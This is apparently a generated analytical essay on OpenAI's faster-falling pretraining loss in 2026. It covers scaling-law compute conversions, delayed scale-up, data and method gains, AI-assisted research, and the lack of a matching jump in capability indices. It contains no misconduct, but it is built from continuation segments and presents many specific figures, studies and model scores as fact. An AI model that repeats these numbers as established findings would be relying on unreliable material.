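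Both analyses concern capability scores, but loss has the same statistical problem. Any part of the fall that came from a one-time jump doesn't count towards the slope. If half of OpenAI's 0.12 fall was a one-time gain, the remaining 0.06 over nine months is 0.08 a year, between three and four times the old rate.

A single drop in February fits OpenAI's models poorly, because loss kept falling afterwards. The catch-up that gw proposes would instead have produced several drops in quick succession, as OpenAI fixed its pretraining and then used computing power it already had for a few progressively larger training runs. Outsiders estimate that a company's largest runs last three to four months, so overlapping runs could fit between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. gw thinks METR made a mistake by leaving this explanation out of its post.

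There are too few 2026 models to distinguish this staircase from a steady slope, because three or four drops close together look much like a straight line. A long plateau followed the earlier fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so the recent fall could also be a temporary burst. The internal model is some evidence for a lasting change, because the decline continued after GPT-6.2 Astra. But it is only one model, and it could be the last step of the same staircase.

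The two explanations imply very different losses in 2027. The projections below start from 0.76 in November 2026 and assume each rate stays constant.

| What happens next | Fall per year | Loss in May 2027 | Loss in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's later slope continues | 0.156 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Loss returns to its average pace since ChatGPT | 0.058 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Loss returns to METR's early slope | 0.022 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

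By May 2027, the first and last projections are 0.07 apart, more than twice the typical scatter assumed above. Two or three new base models from separate pretraining runs should therefore be enough to tell them apart. One model would not be enough, because a single result can be unrepresentative. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than the models before it, but the next several releases had higher losses than GPT-4.5. Distinguishing a return to the average pace from a return to the early slope would take longer, since those projections differ by only 0.04 after a full year.

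OpenAI could shorten the wait by publishing when it finished pretraining each model and the losses of unreleased models from 2025 and 2026. If gw is right, those models should form clusters with nearly equal losses, separated by sudden drops. A steady acceleration would spread them more evenly along the line.

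## How much extra computing power would such a fall in loss take?

A fall of 0.1 nats per token is the same size anywhere on OpenAI's chart, but it takes more computing power the lower a model's loss already is. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham give both slopes as loss per year, so METR's factor of seven doesn't reflect this difference. To compare the computing power required, one has to convert loss into training compute, usually with a scaling law.

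### How loss depends on compute

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to training runs of many sizes and then use to predict larger ones. A common form is

L(C) = E + kC^(−α)

Here C is training compute and E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove. The second term is the reducible loss, which shrinks as compute grows. The exponent α determines how fast it shrinks, and k determines its overall size.

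Suppose E is 0.5 and α is 0.154, and a model has a loss of 0.90, of which 0.40 is reducible. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.154), or 0.70, so the loss drops to 0.78. Another factor of ten brings it to 0.70, and a third to 0.64. These successive tenfold increases in compute lower the loss by 0.12, then 0.08, then 0.06.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) splits a model's loss into the uncertainty in the text, which sets the floor, and the model's own error, which is the only part that can shrink. In the earlier example of a variable that programmers are equally likely to call `count` or `n`, even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.693 nats.

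*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) credits the first systematic study of these laws in language models to Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, and colleagues. That study, from 2020, found that loss fell as a power of compute with an exponent of about 0.05, and its formula had no floor. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind added one and gave the number of weights, N, and the number of training tokens, D, a term each:

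L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so C is roughly 6ND. If a developer picks the N and D that give the lowest loss for the available compute, both terms shrink in proportion to C^(−ab/(a+b)), and the formula reduces to the simpler one above, with α = ab/(a+b). Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a at about 0.34 and b at about 0.28, which makes α about 0.154.

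Researchers still use the simple form, with reservations. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits it only to the lowest loss at each level of compute, so the curve describes well-chosen training runs. A company that trains a smaller model than is ideal, perhaps because it will be cheaper to run, gets a higher loss than the curve predicts. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) leaves out the floor, fits runs between 10^18 and 10^20 operations, and notes that the result depends on the range chosen. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) adds a second power-law term because the rate of improvement can change as compute grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local description of data rather than a universal theorem. An exponent fitted to small runs may therefore be wrong for OpenAI's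 largest ones.

### From 0.90 to 0.76

Rearranging the simple formula gives the compute needed to go from a loss of L₁ to a loss of L₂:

C₂/C₁ = ((L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E))^(1/α)

The constant k cancels out, leaving two unknowns, E and α. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 is roughly the difference between GPT-4 and an unnamed later model, for which *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) also gives a loss of about 0.76. The table shows the extra computing power needed under three sets of assumptions.

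| Floor E | Exponent α | Reducible loss | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 → 0.76 | 29 times as much |
| 0.5 | 0.154 | 0.40 → 0.26 | 16 times as much |
| 0.6 | 0.154 | 0.30 → 0.16 | 59 times as much |

The first row follows the 2020 study, and the other two use the 2022 exponent with assumed floors. Neither exponent comes from OpenAI's code. Raising the assumed floor from 0.5 to 0.6 more than triples the estimated computing power.

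The two constants also have to come from the same fit. Combining the exponent of 0.154 with a floor of zero would imply that the same fall takes only three times the compute, while an exponent of 0.05 with a floor of 0.5 would imply about 5,500 times. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) shows how strongly the constants depend on each other. For six models from the open Pythia series, leaving out the floor changed the fitted exponent by a factor of nearly two and made the fit much worse. Estimating the exponent separately would require an extremely accurate value for the floor, which researchers seldom have.

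OpenAI has more evidence to work with than anyone else. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a law of this form, including its floor, to small models' losses, measured on OpenAI's own codebase. Those models had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, but the prediction of GPT-4's final loss, made shortly after training started, was accurate. So the law can work very well on this kind of text when a company keeps its methods the same.

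The report doesn't give the constants. A reader could try to estimate E and α from its chart of the small models' losses, which scales compute so that GPT-4's equals 1. But those estimates may not apply to the 2026 test, because OpenAI has since changed its tokenizer and methods, and the test may use different files. OpenAI itself may not know the floor. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, report that Pachocki lists an "unknown floor" among the challenges for his proposal.

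### What is known about the floor for code

E can't be higher than the lowest loss any model has reached. For OpenAI's dataset, that puts E below 0.76, and counting the internal model lowers the limit further.

It is hard to say how far the floor, E, is below OpenAI's loss of 0.76. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates a floor of 0.317 nats per byte for a collection of recent text. The best model on that text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, scored 0.334, so only about 5% of its loss was reducible. These figures are per byte and for different text, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's. But if OpenAI's model were equally close to its floor, E would be about 0.72, and with an exponent of 0.154 the fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would have taken some 17,000 times the compute. That is hard to believe, even allowing for better methods, so either the floor for OpenAI's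 code is lower than 0.72 or the exponent is higher than 0.154.

*Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) found that loss on code was generally lower than on ordinary prose but was still falling steeply at the largest scales tested, which gives some reason to expect room for improvement. The exponent may also be different for code. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives the exponent for training data from measurable statistics of the text, and code has different statistics from prose.

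The constants differ even between programming languages. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained 420 small models on seven languages, one language per model, in a separate paper whose main title is also *Scaling Laws for Code*. The estimated floor was lowest for C#, which has strict rules and consistent naming conventions, and highest for Python, which leaves programmers more freedom. Python also had the largest exponents, so its loss fell fastest with more weights and data. If OpenAI's codebase is mostly Python, the high floor would raise the compute estimate and the large exponents would lower it.

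The floor can also change. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) defines it for a pair of datasets, one for training and one for testing, as the loss that an unlimited model would reach on the test text after learning from the training data. Training data that resemble OpenAI's code more closely would therefore lower it. If better data lowered the floor, E, from 0.50 to 0.45 while the loss fell from 0.90 to 0.76, the reducible loss would fall from 0.40 to only 0.31, and the compute multiple would be about 5 instead of 16.

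### What the factor of seven becomes

The table uses the same formula to convert METR's two slopes into the number of times per year that compute would have had to double to keep up with the fitted line. As estimated earlier, that line passes through about 0.95 at ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, 0.88 at the bend in February 2026 and 0.76 in November 2026.

| Assumptions | Doublings per year before the bend | Doublings per year after the bend | Ratio |
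|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0, α = 0.05 | 0.7 | 5.5 | about 8 |
| E = 0.5, α = 0.154 | 0.5 | 4.6 | about 9 |
| E = 0.6, α = 0.154 | 0.7 | 6.8 | about 10 |

On this measure the acceleration is more than sevenfold, because the later fall took place at a lower loss, where the same reduction takes more compute. The ratio varies less than the compute estimates, since changing E or α affects both periods. But it depends on the uncertain early slope and assumes that the floor did not change. If better training data lowered the floor in 2026, the true ratio would be smaller.

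Doublings of compute don't measure what models can do, either. A model trained with twice the compute isn't twice as useful, and the formula doesn't predict how much more it can do.

For loss to keep falling at METR's later rate, computing power would need a far larger increase than it had in 2026. The next table compares the fall of 0.12 between February and November 2026 with a second fall of the same size over the following nine months.

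| Assumptions | Compute needed for 0.88 → 0.76 | Compute needed for 0.76 → 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| E = 0, α = 0.05 | 19 times as much | 31 times as much |
| E = 0.5, α = 0.154 | 12 times as much | 56 times as much |
| E = 0.6, α = 0.154 | 38 times as much | about 8,100 times as much |

A straight line on the chart therefore requires compute, or whatever replaces it, to grow at an ever faster rate. If the floor is 0.6, the line would reach it in about a year and could not continue. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) makes the general point that improvement has to slow as loss approaches the floor.

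If E is 0.5 and OpenAI again multiplies its compute by 12 in nine months, the loss would fall by 0.08 instead of 0.12, to about 0.68. The decline would slow even though compute was growing as fast as before. A slower decline in 2027 would therefore not by itself show that the causes of the 2026 acceleration had gone away.

### Better methods as extra compute

So far, "compute" has stood for more than the number of operations a company pays for. A better training method can reach the same loss with fewer operations, and researchers usually express this algorithmic progress as a multiplier on compute:

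L = E + k(MC)^(−α)

M is the multiplier, and the product MC is often called effective compute. If a new method halves the operations needed, M doubles. The multiples in the tables above are increases in effective compute. A 16-fold increase could come from 16 times the operations with unchanged methods, from four times the operations with methods four times as efficient, or from methods alone. OpenAI's chart shows dates rather than compute, so it can't be used to distinguish these cases.

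The multiplier is less reliable than it looks, because many methods help large training runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the model's weights. It might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 in a run of 10^25. If a company discovers such a method while its runs are small and then scales up, anyone who later compares runs with and without it will attribute the larger gain to the method, even though part of that gain came from the extra hardware.

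Davidson's second example shows how two reasonable measurements can give different results. In 2025, a company trains its best model with 10^25 operations. In 2026, it uses better methods and 3 × 10^25 operations, and gets a model that the old methods could have matched only with 10^26. Dividing 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 gives an efficiency gain of about 3.3. The company could instead test the new methods in a run of 10^25 operations, the same size as in 2025. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5.

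Effective compute grew tenfold, however the growth is divided between methods and hardware. Three times as many operations, multiplied by a 2.5-fold gain from the new methods, account for a factor of 7.5. The remaining factor of 1.3 comes from using the new methods at a larger scale, and whether to credit it to methods or hardware is a matter of convention.

Davidson cares about the difference because of a debate over whether AI systems that improve their own software could set off runaway progress without more hardware. In that scenario compute stays nearly constant, so the smaller number is the relevant one. He expects the correction to be modest, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. The correction could be larger for comparisons over several years, such as between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, because a method could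 have gained much of its value from larger training runs.

Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations in their runs, a millionth of the compute in Davidson's example, so they could have missed most of the benefit of methods that help only in large runs. Even so, if the efficiency gains they found from better data and better models multiply, the total is about 44-fold from 2019 to 2025, or 1.9-fold a year, nearly one doubling.

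Under the assumptions above, OpenAI's effective compute, which combines hardware and methods, grew by only 0.5 to 0.7 doublings a year before the bend. That is slower than the improvement from published methods and public data alone, which would be odd for a leading company. The assumed constants may be wrong for OpenAI's code, or the chart may not show some early progress, for example if a change of tokenizer was not corrected for. Alternatively, OpenAI may have put less compute into the base models of its main line than it could have, which would have left it with a lot of catching up to do in 2026.

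## What made the loss fall faster?

OpenAI could have lowered its loss by putting more computing power into pretraining, training on better data, or using better methods. AI systems that help with research could also have sped up the work on data and methods. Several of these probably happened at once, so the question is how much each could have contributed. Under the scaling assumptions used earlier, the fall in loss from 0.88 to 0.76 between February and November 2026 corresponds to using 12 to 38 times as much effective compute.

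Ordinary progress would account for only a small part of that. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of this progress, in which the training compute needed to reach the same performance halves every six to eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed falls about threefold a year, counting both better data and better techniques. At these rates, nine months of progress would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2.2 to 2.8, which leaves a factor of 4 to 17 to explain.

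### A delayed scale-up

gw's catch-up explanation is that much of this progress was delayed until OpenAI fixed its pretraining and could use two years of stored-up research and spare computing power together, starting with Spud. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat".

This explanation could account for the factor of 12 to 38 that OpenAI needed. If OpenAI's researchers kept improving their methods by the usual factor of three or four a year, two years of unused improvements would give a factor of 9 to 16. Another nine months of ordinary progress would bring the total to between 20 and 45, before counting any extra hardware.

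This only works if OpenAI had not already used those improvements to lower its loss. It seems to have used many of them to cut costs instead. Developers paid $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 when it came out in March 2023, and $1.25 for GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5's base model predicted OpenAI's code hardly any better than GPT-4's. Chips improved and competition grew over the same period, so better methods explain only part of this 24-fold drop in price. A company that learns to build the same model for less money can either lower its price or spend the savings on a better model. For its main line of models, OpenAI mostly chose lower prices until 2026.

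The loss may also have stayed level through most of 2024 and 2025 because OpenAI kept building on the same base model, rather than because a series of new ones failed to improve. Tests of what the models know about events in different months suggest that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all came from one pretrained model, which OpenAI later updated with newer text.

OpenAI had GPT-4.5, a larger model with a clearly lower loss, ready by February 2025. But it charged developers $75 per million input tokens and withdrew the model from its developer platform that July. OpenAI's apparent failure to scale may have had less to do with training a big model than with making one cheap enough to use.

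GPT-4.5 is also a fairer starting point for judging 2026, because it was the best base model OpenAI had released at the time, as GPT-6.2 Astra was in November 2026. METR's fitted line passes through about 0.85 at the release of GPT-5.5, whose loss was similar to GPT-4.5's. Going from 0.85 to 0.76 takes 7 to 18 times the effective compute, on the same assumptions as before. Over the 21 months between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, effective compute would have grown by a factor of three to five a year, close to what outsiders expect from better methods and data alone. If OpenAI also used more hardware for Astra, there may be no acceleration to explain on this comparison. The result is sensitive to GPT-4.5's exact loss, however, and the factor would be about four to seven a year if that loss was 0.87.

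The timing doesn't quite fit gw's explanation. METR's trend bends in February, when GPT-5.3 came out, but Spud dates from around March. This may be because METR fitted two lines that have to meet, so a sharp drop in April could produce a bend some weeks earlier. GPT-5.3 also looks like a modest step in other respects. *AGI Progress Journal* (2026) records METR's estimates of the longest software tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. The estimate was 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 6.6 for GPT-5.2.

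gw's evidence comes from two places. Brockman's remark about two years of research coming to fruition supports the idea of stored-up research. For the failure to scale up, gw cites SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. Neither shows how much more computing power OpenAI put into its 2026 models. Its campus in Abilene, Texas, with a planned capacity of about a gigawatt, was due for completion that year, so the company had more hardware to use. But it also needs hardware for reinforcement learning and for serving customers.

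If OpenAI was catching up after a pause, a competitor that never paused should have a steadier curve. According to Techkoll, METR has since noted that OpenAI's loss was relatively flat before 2026, while the loss Kaplan published for Anthropic's models kept falling.

### Better training data

Better data can lower the loss without more computing power. In Patel and Han's experiment, better data cut the compute that small models needed by a factor of 12 from 2019 to 2025, while better models and methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. For each year, they took the methods from a published recipe for building and training a model, and the data from a public collection of text.

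The training recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. Their differences include the rule for adjusting the weights and the way the model represents word order. The oldest collection of training text, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb, one of the newest, is far larger, and its makers trained a separate program to predict which pages would help a model most.

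The gains from data and from recipes were mostly independent of each other. A model that added one effect for the data and one for the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores. A company could therefore get most of the gain from better data without changing its recipe.

However, data improving at its historical pace would have done little for OpenAI in nine months. A factor of 12 over six years is about 1.5 a year, or 1.4 in nine months. The lowest estimate of OpenAI's gain is also a factor of 12, so better data could explain even that gain only if OpenAI had made six years of data progress in nine months.

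Patel and Han also doubt that their result carries over fully to large models. A small model can hold little information, so it needs good training text, while a large one can learn from the useful parts of a lot of mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and repeating that text dozens of times produces a worse model than using a bigger collection of lower average quality. The leading companies need a great deal of text because they train their models on up to 100 times more than would be ideal for the training budget alone, in order to get smaller models that are cheaper to run.

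However, the experiment left out synthetic data, which is text that AI models generate to train other models. AI companies use it widely. Good synthetic code could have given OpenAI a gain that no public collection offered. It would also have helped more on OpenAI's test, which consists of code, than on Patel and Han's test, which is mostly multiple-choice questions.

Newer training data explains the start of the fall better than it explains the whole fall. The same tests of what the models know suggest that OpenAI may have built GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's original pretraining run and redone a later part of the training on newer text. That could have lowered the loss slightly in February and March without a larger model or a new method. But most of the fall came with GPT-5.5 and its successors, and GPT-5.5 seems to have had a completely new pretraining run.

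### Better methods found by people

The loss could have fallen faster because OpenAI's researchers found one unusually good method, or combined several that they had developed separately. They can't have become several times more productive overnight.

Gains of the necessary size seem possible. Magic reports that its pretraining is more than ten times as efficient as that of open base models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Nvidia. It estimates much smaller gains at other companies. Relative to Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K2, it puts the improvement at 2.5 times for Kimi K3 and 3.3 times for Meta's Muse Spark, which is about a normal year's progress. A discovery like Magic's at OpenAI could explain most of the lowest estimate of 12, but if OpenAI's progress was more like Moonshot's or Meta's, methods from that year alone would explain only a small part.

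A single breakthrough would also be a poor match for a loss that fell over several releases. A series of breakthroughs would fit better, but that wouldn't explain why they all came in 2026. gw's answer is that OpenAI's researchers had already made them over the previous two years, but the company could only now put them to use.

This is more plausible because many methods, such as Davidson's example of mixture of experts, help large models a lot but barely help small ones. OpenAI would have gained little from such methods while its main base models were modest in size. Scaling up would then have made several of them useful at once, and two years of accumulated research could have contributed more than the factor of 9 to 16 estimated above.

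Patel and Han suspect that much research on models has mattered because it made larger runs possible at all, which is another reason not to separate methods from scale too sharply. As a run grows, the signals that adjust the weights can grow out of control or shrink to nothing, chips can run out of memory, and training can become too slow. A developer has to solve these problems before it can use its extra hardware. OpenAI may therefore have failed to scale up during those two years because it lacked the methods to do so.

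Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR staff member, who posts as Tenobrus, as saying that the recent acceleration in AI research appears to come in very large part from gains in compute efficiency rather than from more compute. Tenobrus was describing AI companies in general and did not say who, or what, found the improvements.

### AI speeding up the research

AI systems may already have been doing much of the research. Of the possible explanations, this one would have the largest consequences, because better models would then help build even better ones. The most detailed outside investigation of this took place at Anthropic, not OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training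 compute, staff numbers and AI use.

They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

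METR saw far more than these scores. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of its access, which covered pretraining metrics, training compute, scores of unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published version, and METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

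Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting most of the current speed-up to AI. Cotra did not work on the assessment and has not seen the full version. Without those reasons, the public has little means of checking METR's judgement. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

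Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up was close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly described it as "not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the same document gave a figure just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

The LessWrong user nostalgebraist offers a different reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's capability scores started to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI agents with that because they were too weak. Anthropic's scores went through a similar change in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that this may be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year later. If so, Anthropic's speed-up would be very little evidence about OpenAI's pretraining. Reinforcement learning comes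 after pretraining, and according to Techkoll's summary, Kaplan reports that it greatly improved Anthropic's models but hardly changed their loss.

Even if METR is right and AI had the same effect at OpenAI, AI would not explain the whole fall. If AI had doubled the pace of improvement in methods and data for all nine months, the gain would have risen from 2.2–2.8 to about 5–8. Tripling the pace would give 11–22, which covers only the lower part of the 12–38 range. Two years of stored research would have contributed more than doubling the pace would have.

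Cotra's reasoning about Anthropic shows how hard larger speed-ups are to achieve. Effective compute comes from both better methods and extra hardware, so to double overall progress, AI would have to make methods improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI does not automatically provide more of it. In a simple model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so improving methods two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much research labour. Cotra raises this to about ten, because the easiest discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff estimate that their own speed-up is about twelvefold.

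OpenAI's effective compute doubled roughly eight to ten times as often after February 2026 as before. If AI had caused the entire change by speeding up research, the same model implies that OpenAI would have needed 64 to 100 times as much research labour, an implausible figure that is several times what even Anthropic's staff report. The slow years before 2026 are therefore better explained by what OpenAI chose or failed to do with its research than by a lack of AI help.

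### Did the help come early enough?

GPT-5.3 Codex came out on 5 February 2026, so OpenAI must have settled most of the data and methods for its base model in 2025, when AI agents were considerably weaker. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports a main result from *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's study of how its researchers work. In March 2026, agents could independently complete 23% of tasks that would take a human researcher two to four hours. By October, they completed 46%. In the autumn of 2025, the share was presumably below 23%.

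The evidence from Anthropic also points to 2026 rather than 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the company's speed-up in late 2025. Anthropic reports that its engineers began merging more code in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. The increase steepened in 2026, as models began working on their own for longer. By the second quarter, a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

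METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July 2026. By then, OpenAI's loss had been falling quickly for about five months.

AI help is therefore unlikely to have started the faster fall, but it could have contributed to the later part. If gw's dates are right, OpenAI finished GPT-6.2 Astra's base model in August or September 2026, when its agents were much more capable than at the start of the year. 虎嗅网 reports that one researcher on Astra's pretraining traced a key insight to a discussion with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and that another's idea for an algorithm worked only after Codex suggested a change. These are just two cases, and a colleague might have made the same suggestions, but both concern pretraining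 methods, which directly affect the loss.

New agents also take time to affect later models, and dprkay expects this delay to be fairly long at Anthropic. Researchers first have to learn to use an agent well, then find improvements with it, test them on small models and wait for the next large run. An agent that became useful in March might have little effect on base models until late summer.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) is more sceptical about how much the agents can do. Naam compares forecasts with OpenAI's internal data and finds that the length of task its agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than forecast. By Naam's figures, such tasks take a human only about 12 minutes. This is compatible with a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, because reliability falls gradually as tasks get longer.

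For research, the lower success rate may be the more relevant one. A researcher can start twenty attempts, throw away the failures and keep one good idea, provided the results are easy to check. They often are in pretraining, where a small test run shows whether a change lowers the loss. Patel and Han cite a related point from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that past improvements in training data look like the kind of progress automated researchers could make simply by trying things out.

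Pachocki also seems to think that most of AI's effect is still to come. 虎嗅网 reports that he expects a possible "avalanche" in deep-learning research around 2027, once AI really takes part in developing pretraining algorithms. That would be an odd forecast if he believed AI had already caused most of the fall in 2026.

### Data that would separate the causes

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham also discuss what additional data would help to interpret the trend. OpenAI probably has the most useful figures already.

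| What OpenAI could publish | What it would test |
|---|---|
| The training compute of each base model | Whether the fall came from larger runs or from better data and methods |
| Losses of small models trained by one method on its 2024 data and its 2026 data | How much of the fall came from better data |
| The date when each new method first worked in a small test | Whether OpenAI was using stored research. If it was, most of the dates fall in 2024 and 2025. |
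| The gain in efficiency each quarter, always measured at the same training compute | Whether research itself became faster, and whether it did so as agents improved |

Raschka has asked for the first of these. The last is close to what Davidson recommends, because holding compute fixed keeps the effect of a larger training run from being mistaken for better research. If gw is right, the quarterly gains were fairly steady from 2024 onward but were applied to large models only later. If AI sped up the research, the quarterly gains grew during 2026.

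Growing gains would not prove that AI was responsible, because OpenAI could have hired more researchers or given them more computing power for experiments. Cotra notes that under Anthropic's safety policy, too, a doubling of progress counts towards the threshold only if AI, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, plausibly caused it. To apply that test to OpenAI, outsiders would also need its research staff numbers and experiment budget for each quarter.

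## Why do capability scores show no matching break?

OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster in early 2026, but two broad measures of AI capabilities, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the METR Capability Index (MCI), show no matching change. Three METR researchers discussed the mismatch in a research note of 5 December 2026. According to Techkoll, they think a base model's loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence, so one might have expected the capability scores to rise faster too.

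### How each index produces a single score

Epoch AI calculates ECI by fitting one statistical model to results from many benchmarks. It uses those results to estimate both how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is. A plain average would be misleading, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and most AI models have been tested on only some of them. An AI model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

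The fit assumes that a model's expected result on a benchmark follows an S-shaped logistic curve. Epoch AI gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a determines how steeply the chance rises with ability. If two hypothetical benchmarks have difficulties of 140 and 160, both with a = 0.2, a model with an ability of 150 would get 88% on the easier one and 12% on the harder one. At 160 it would get 98% and 50%. Those ten points of ability add 10 percentage points on the first benchmark and 38 on the second, so most of the information about strong models comes from hard tests.

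Epoch AI chose an arbitrary scale, setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Old scores can change when new results come in. GPT-5.1 had 149.6 in Epoch AI's September 2026 table, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5.1* page later listed it at 151.

MCI is a similar index based on METR's own tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's capability update for the fourth quarter of 2026, explains how METR models the index. METR gives models a large set of tasks that people have also done, and rates each task's difficulty by how long people took. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

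METR uses the same task results to calculate its better-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The time horizon doubled every four months on METR's original plot. When Epoch AI launched ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling. At that rate, ECI's recent pace of 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months, so the two measures showed fairly similar rates of progress.

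### OpenAI's scores through 2026

The table compares OpenAI's scores with the trend that Epoch AI fitted to every company's reasoning models that set a new record on release. The trend rises by 14 points a year from September 2024.

| Model | Release | ECI | Trend on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 157.1 |
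| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 163.1 |

The faster fall in loss starts with GPT-5.3, but that model's capability score is slightly below the trend, and later models score within about two points of the trend.

Epoch AI first rated GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That version of the index put GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, compared with 161 in the table, so Astra's score would be about 165 on the table's scale. The trend value for Astra's release date is 165.3.

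The newest scores are a little higher. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now top the index. Epoch AI gives the best score as 173, or about 172 on the table's scale after adjusting for the recent shift. The old trend predicts 168 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174, so the top score is within the expected range even if it belongs to OpenAI's model.

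### How large a break should one expect?

Loss falling seven times faster would not make ECI rise seven times faster, because most of the earlier rise in ECI did not come from lower loss. The jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 gives a rough estimate of how many ECI points a fall in loss adds. GPT-4 scores 9 to 13 points higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo did in June 2023, depending on the version of GPT-4, and its loss is about 0.08 lower. At that rate, the fall of 0.12 between February and November 2026 would by itself have added 13 to 20 points.

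Post-training should have raised the score further. Loss hardly moved in 2025, so post-training must account for most of that year's 14-point gain, which works out to perhaps 8 points in nine months. Pretraining and post-training together would have raised OpenAI's score by 21 to 28 points, two to nearly three times the usual pace. The actual rise was at most about 16 points, from GPT-5.3 Codex's 156 to 172.

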